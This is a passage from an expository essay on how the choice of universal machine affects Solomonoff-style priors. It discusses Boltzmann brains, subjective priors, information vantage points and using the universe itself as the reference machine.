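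Müller avoids an arbitrary choice of machine by giving up precise answers to questions that depend on a few bits. He still claims that an observer should expect ordinary experiences next, and not those of a disintegrating Boltzmann brain, however many such brains exist. But for any one observer state, a contrived machine could make disintegration the continuation with the shortest description. The claim therefore holds only for states that contain much more information than the machine's peculiarities do, and nobody has defined how much more is enough.

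### Accepting a subjective prior

Many Bayesians hold that a prior expresses a person's own assumptions. They don't expect everyone to start with the same one, so Neth's dilemma doesn't surprise them. But they have to accept that two agents with the same evidence may disagree by a factor of 1024 about where they are, without either having made a mistake. The prior is then no longer an objective starting point for an agent.

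Ebtekar and colleagues propose making the choice less personal by giving the universal machine access to all the information the agent already has, which they call its information vantage point. Something then has a short description if it is easy to specify using that information. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to specify the play, while someone else might need the full text.

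They prove that another predictor can outperform Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would do better, but the agent cannot obtain that program now.

For a program running on a computer, the vantage point includes the program's own code. A hypothesis could therefore refer to the agent in a few bits, which Kosoy wanted in order to weaken simulation hypotheses. The drawback is that simplicity then depends on the agent's position, so agents with different information start with different priors. The guarantee also covers only data that the agent receives. If A and B always look the same to the agent, the guarantee doesn't establish that their relative odds from that vantage point are right.

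### Taking the universe as the machine

A universe that can run every program is itself a universal machine, so one could measure description length in its language. Lewandowski and colleagues do this when they measure the complexity of an embedded agent's behaviour in their big-world model. They adopt it as a convention and do not propose it as a prior for the agent.

Used as a prior, the proposal would give all agents in the same universe one shared standard. But an agent would have to know the laws of its universe before it could calculate how probable those laws were. The true laws would have a very short description, while the description of any rival laws would have to include an interpreter. An agent that mistook Newtonian physics for the true laws would adopt the wrong prior and have no independent standard for discovering the mistake. The proposal therefore works better as a standard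 for an outside theorist than as a starting point for the agent.

Even the correct laws would leave part of the machine unspecified. The rules of the Game of Life don't determine which cells hold the program, which hold the output, or in what order to read them. A different convention could make A's address shorter than B's.
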